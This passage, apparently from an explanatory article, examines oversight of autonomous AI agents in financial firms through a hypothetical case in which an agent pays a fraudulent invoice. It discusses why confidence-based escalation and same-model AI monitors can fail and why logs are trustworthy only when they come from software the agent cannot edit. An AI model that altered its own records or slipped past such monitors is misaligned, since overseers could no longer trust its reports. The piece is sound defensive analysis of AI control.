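It also matters who decides that a case has reached a limit. Shankar S, another respondent to the FSB, approves of many of the controls in the FSB's report, such as boundaries on agents' actions, controls on executing transactions and monitoring intermediate steps. But in one of the report's examples, a person steps in when the AI's outputs have low confidence, and Shankar S objects that the FSB has left out the oversight's independence from the system, the criterion that matters more as autonomy increases.

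This is a strong objection. If the agent is certain that Harlow's new account number is genuine, a rule that depends on its confidence will never alert anyone. Cedar's rule about changed bank details works however confident the agent is, as long as separate payment software applies it. Low confidence can still be a useful extra signal, but it should not be the only way for a case to reach a person.

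An AI that supervises another AI may also lack independence. According to Shaping Tomorrow, the International Organization of Securities Commissions reported in May 2026 that some of its members were already experimenting with this kind of supervision, and that concern about control and accountability was rising. A second AI could read all 2,000 actions, which would solve Cedar's shortage of reviewers. But if it ran on the same model as the agent, it might also fail to detect the fraudulent invoice. Cedar would have to test the second AI with planted errors, as it would a human reviewer, and someone would still have to be accountable for both systems.

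### What a log can prove

An agent can leave a far more complete record than a clerk. At 2,000 actions a day, Cedar would collect half a million entries in 250 working days. An examiner could use them to reconstruct how the agent came to pay the wrong account, which would be impossible if Cedar had recorded only the final payment.

But a log entry with "payment approved", an employee's name and the time proves only that the employee clicked. It doesn't show whether the changed bank details were on the screen, whether the employee understood them, or whether anyone could still have stopped the payment. Logs are more useful for showing that oversight didn't happen, as Cigna's review times did.

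To make its records more informative, Cedar could save what the reviewer saw with each decision, note which documents the reviewer opened, and ask for a short reason whenever someone approved a payment to a new account. It should keep the results of planted errors and drills in the same place. The log has to come from software that the agent cannot edit, or the examiner would be relying on the agent's own record of its work. Even a separate log can have gaps, as the one for Microsoft's Copilot did.

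Somebody also has to act on the records. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* distinguishes governance from a policy that only tells staff not to use unapproved AI tools. Governance requires auditable evidence that staff follow the instruction and a defined consequence when they don't. The same standard would suit Cedar's reviewers. If the log shows that an employee approved 100 payments in four minutes, the examiner should ask to see what Cedar did about it the next day.
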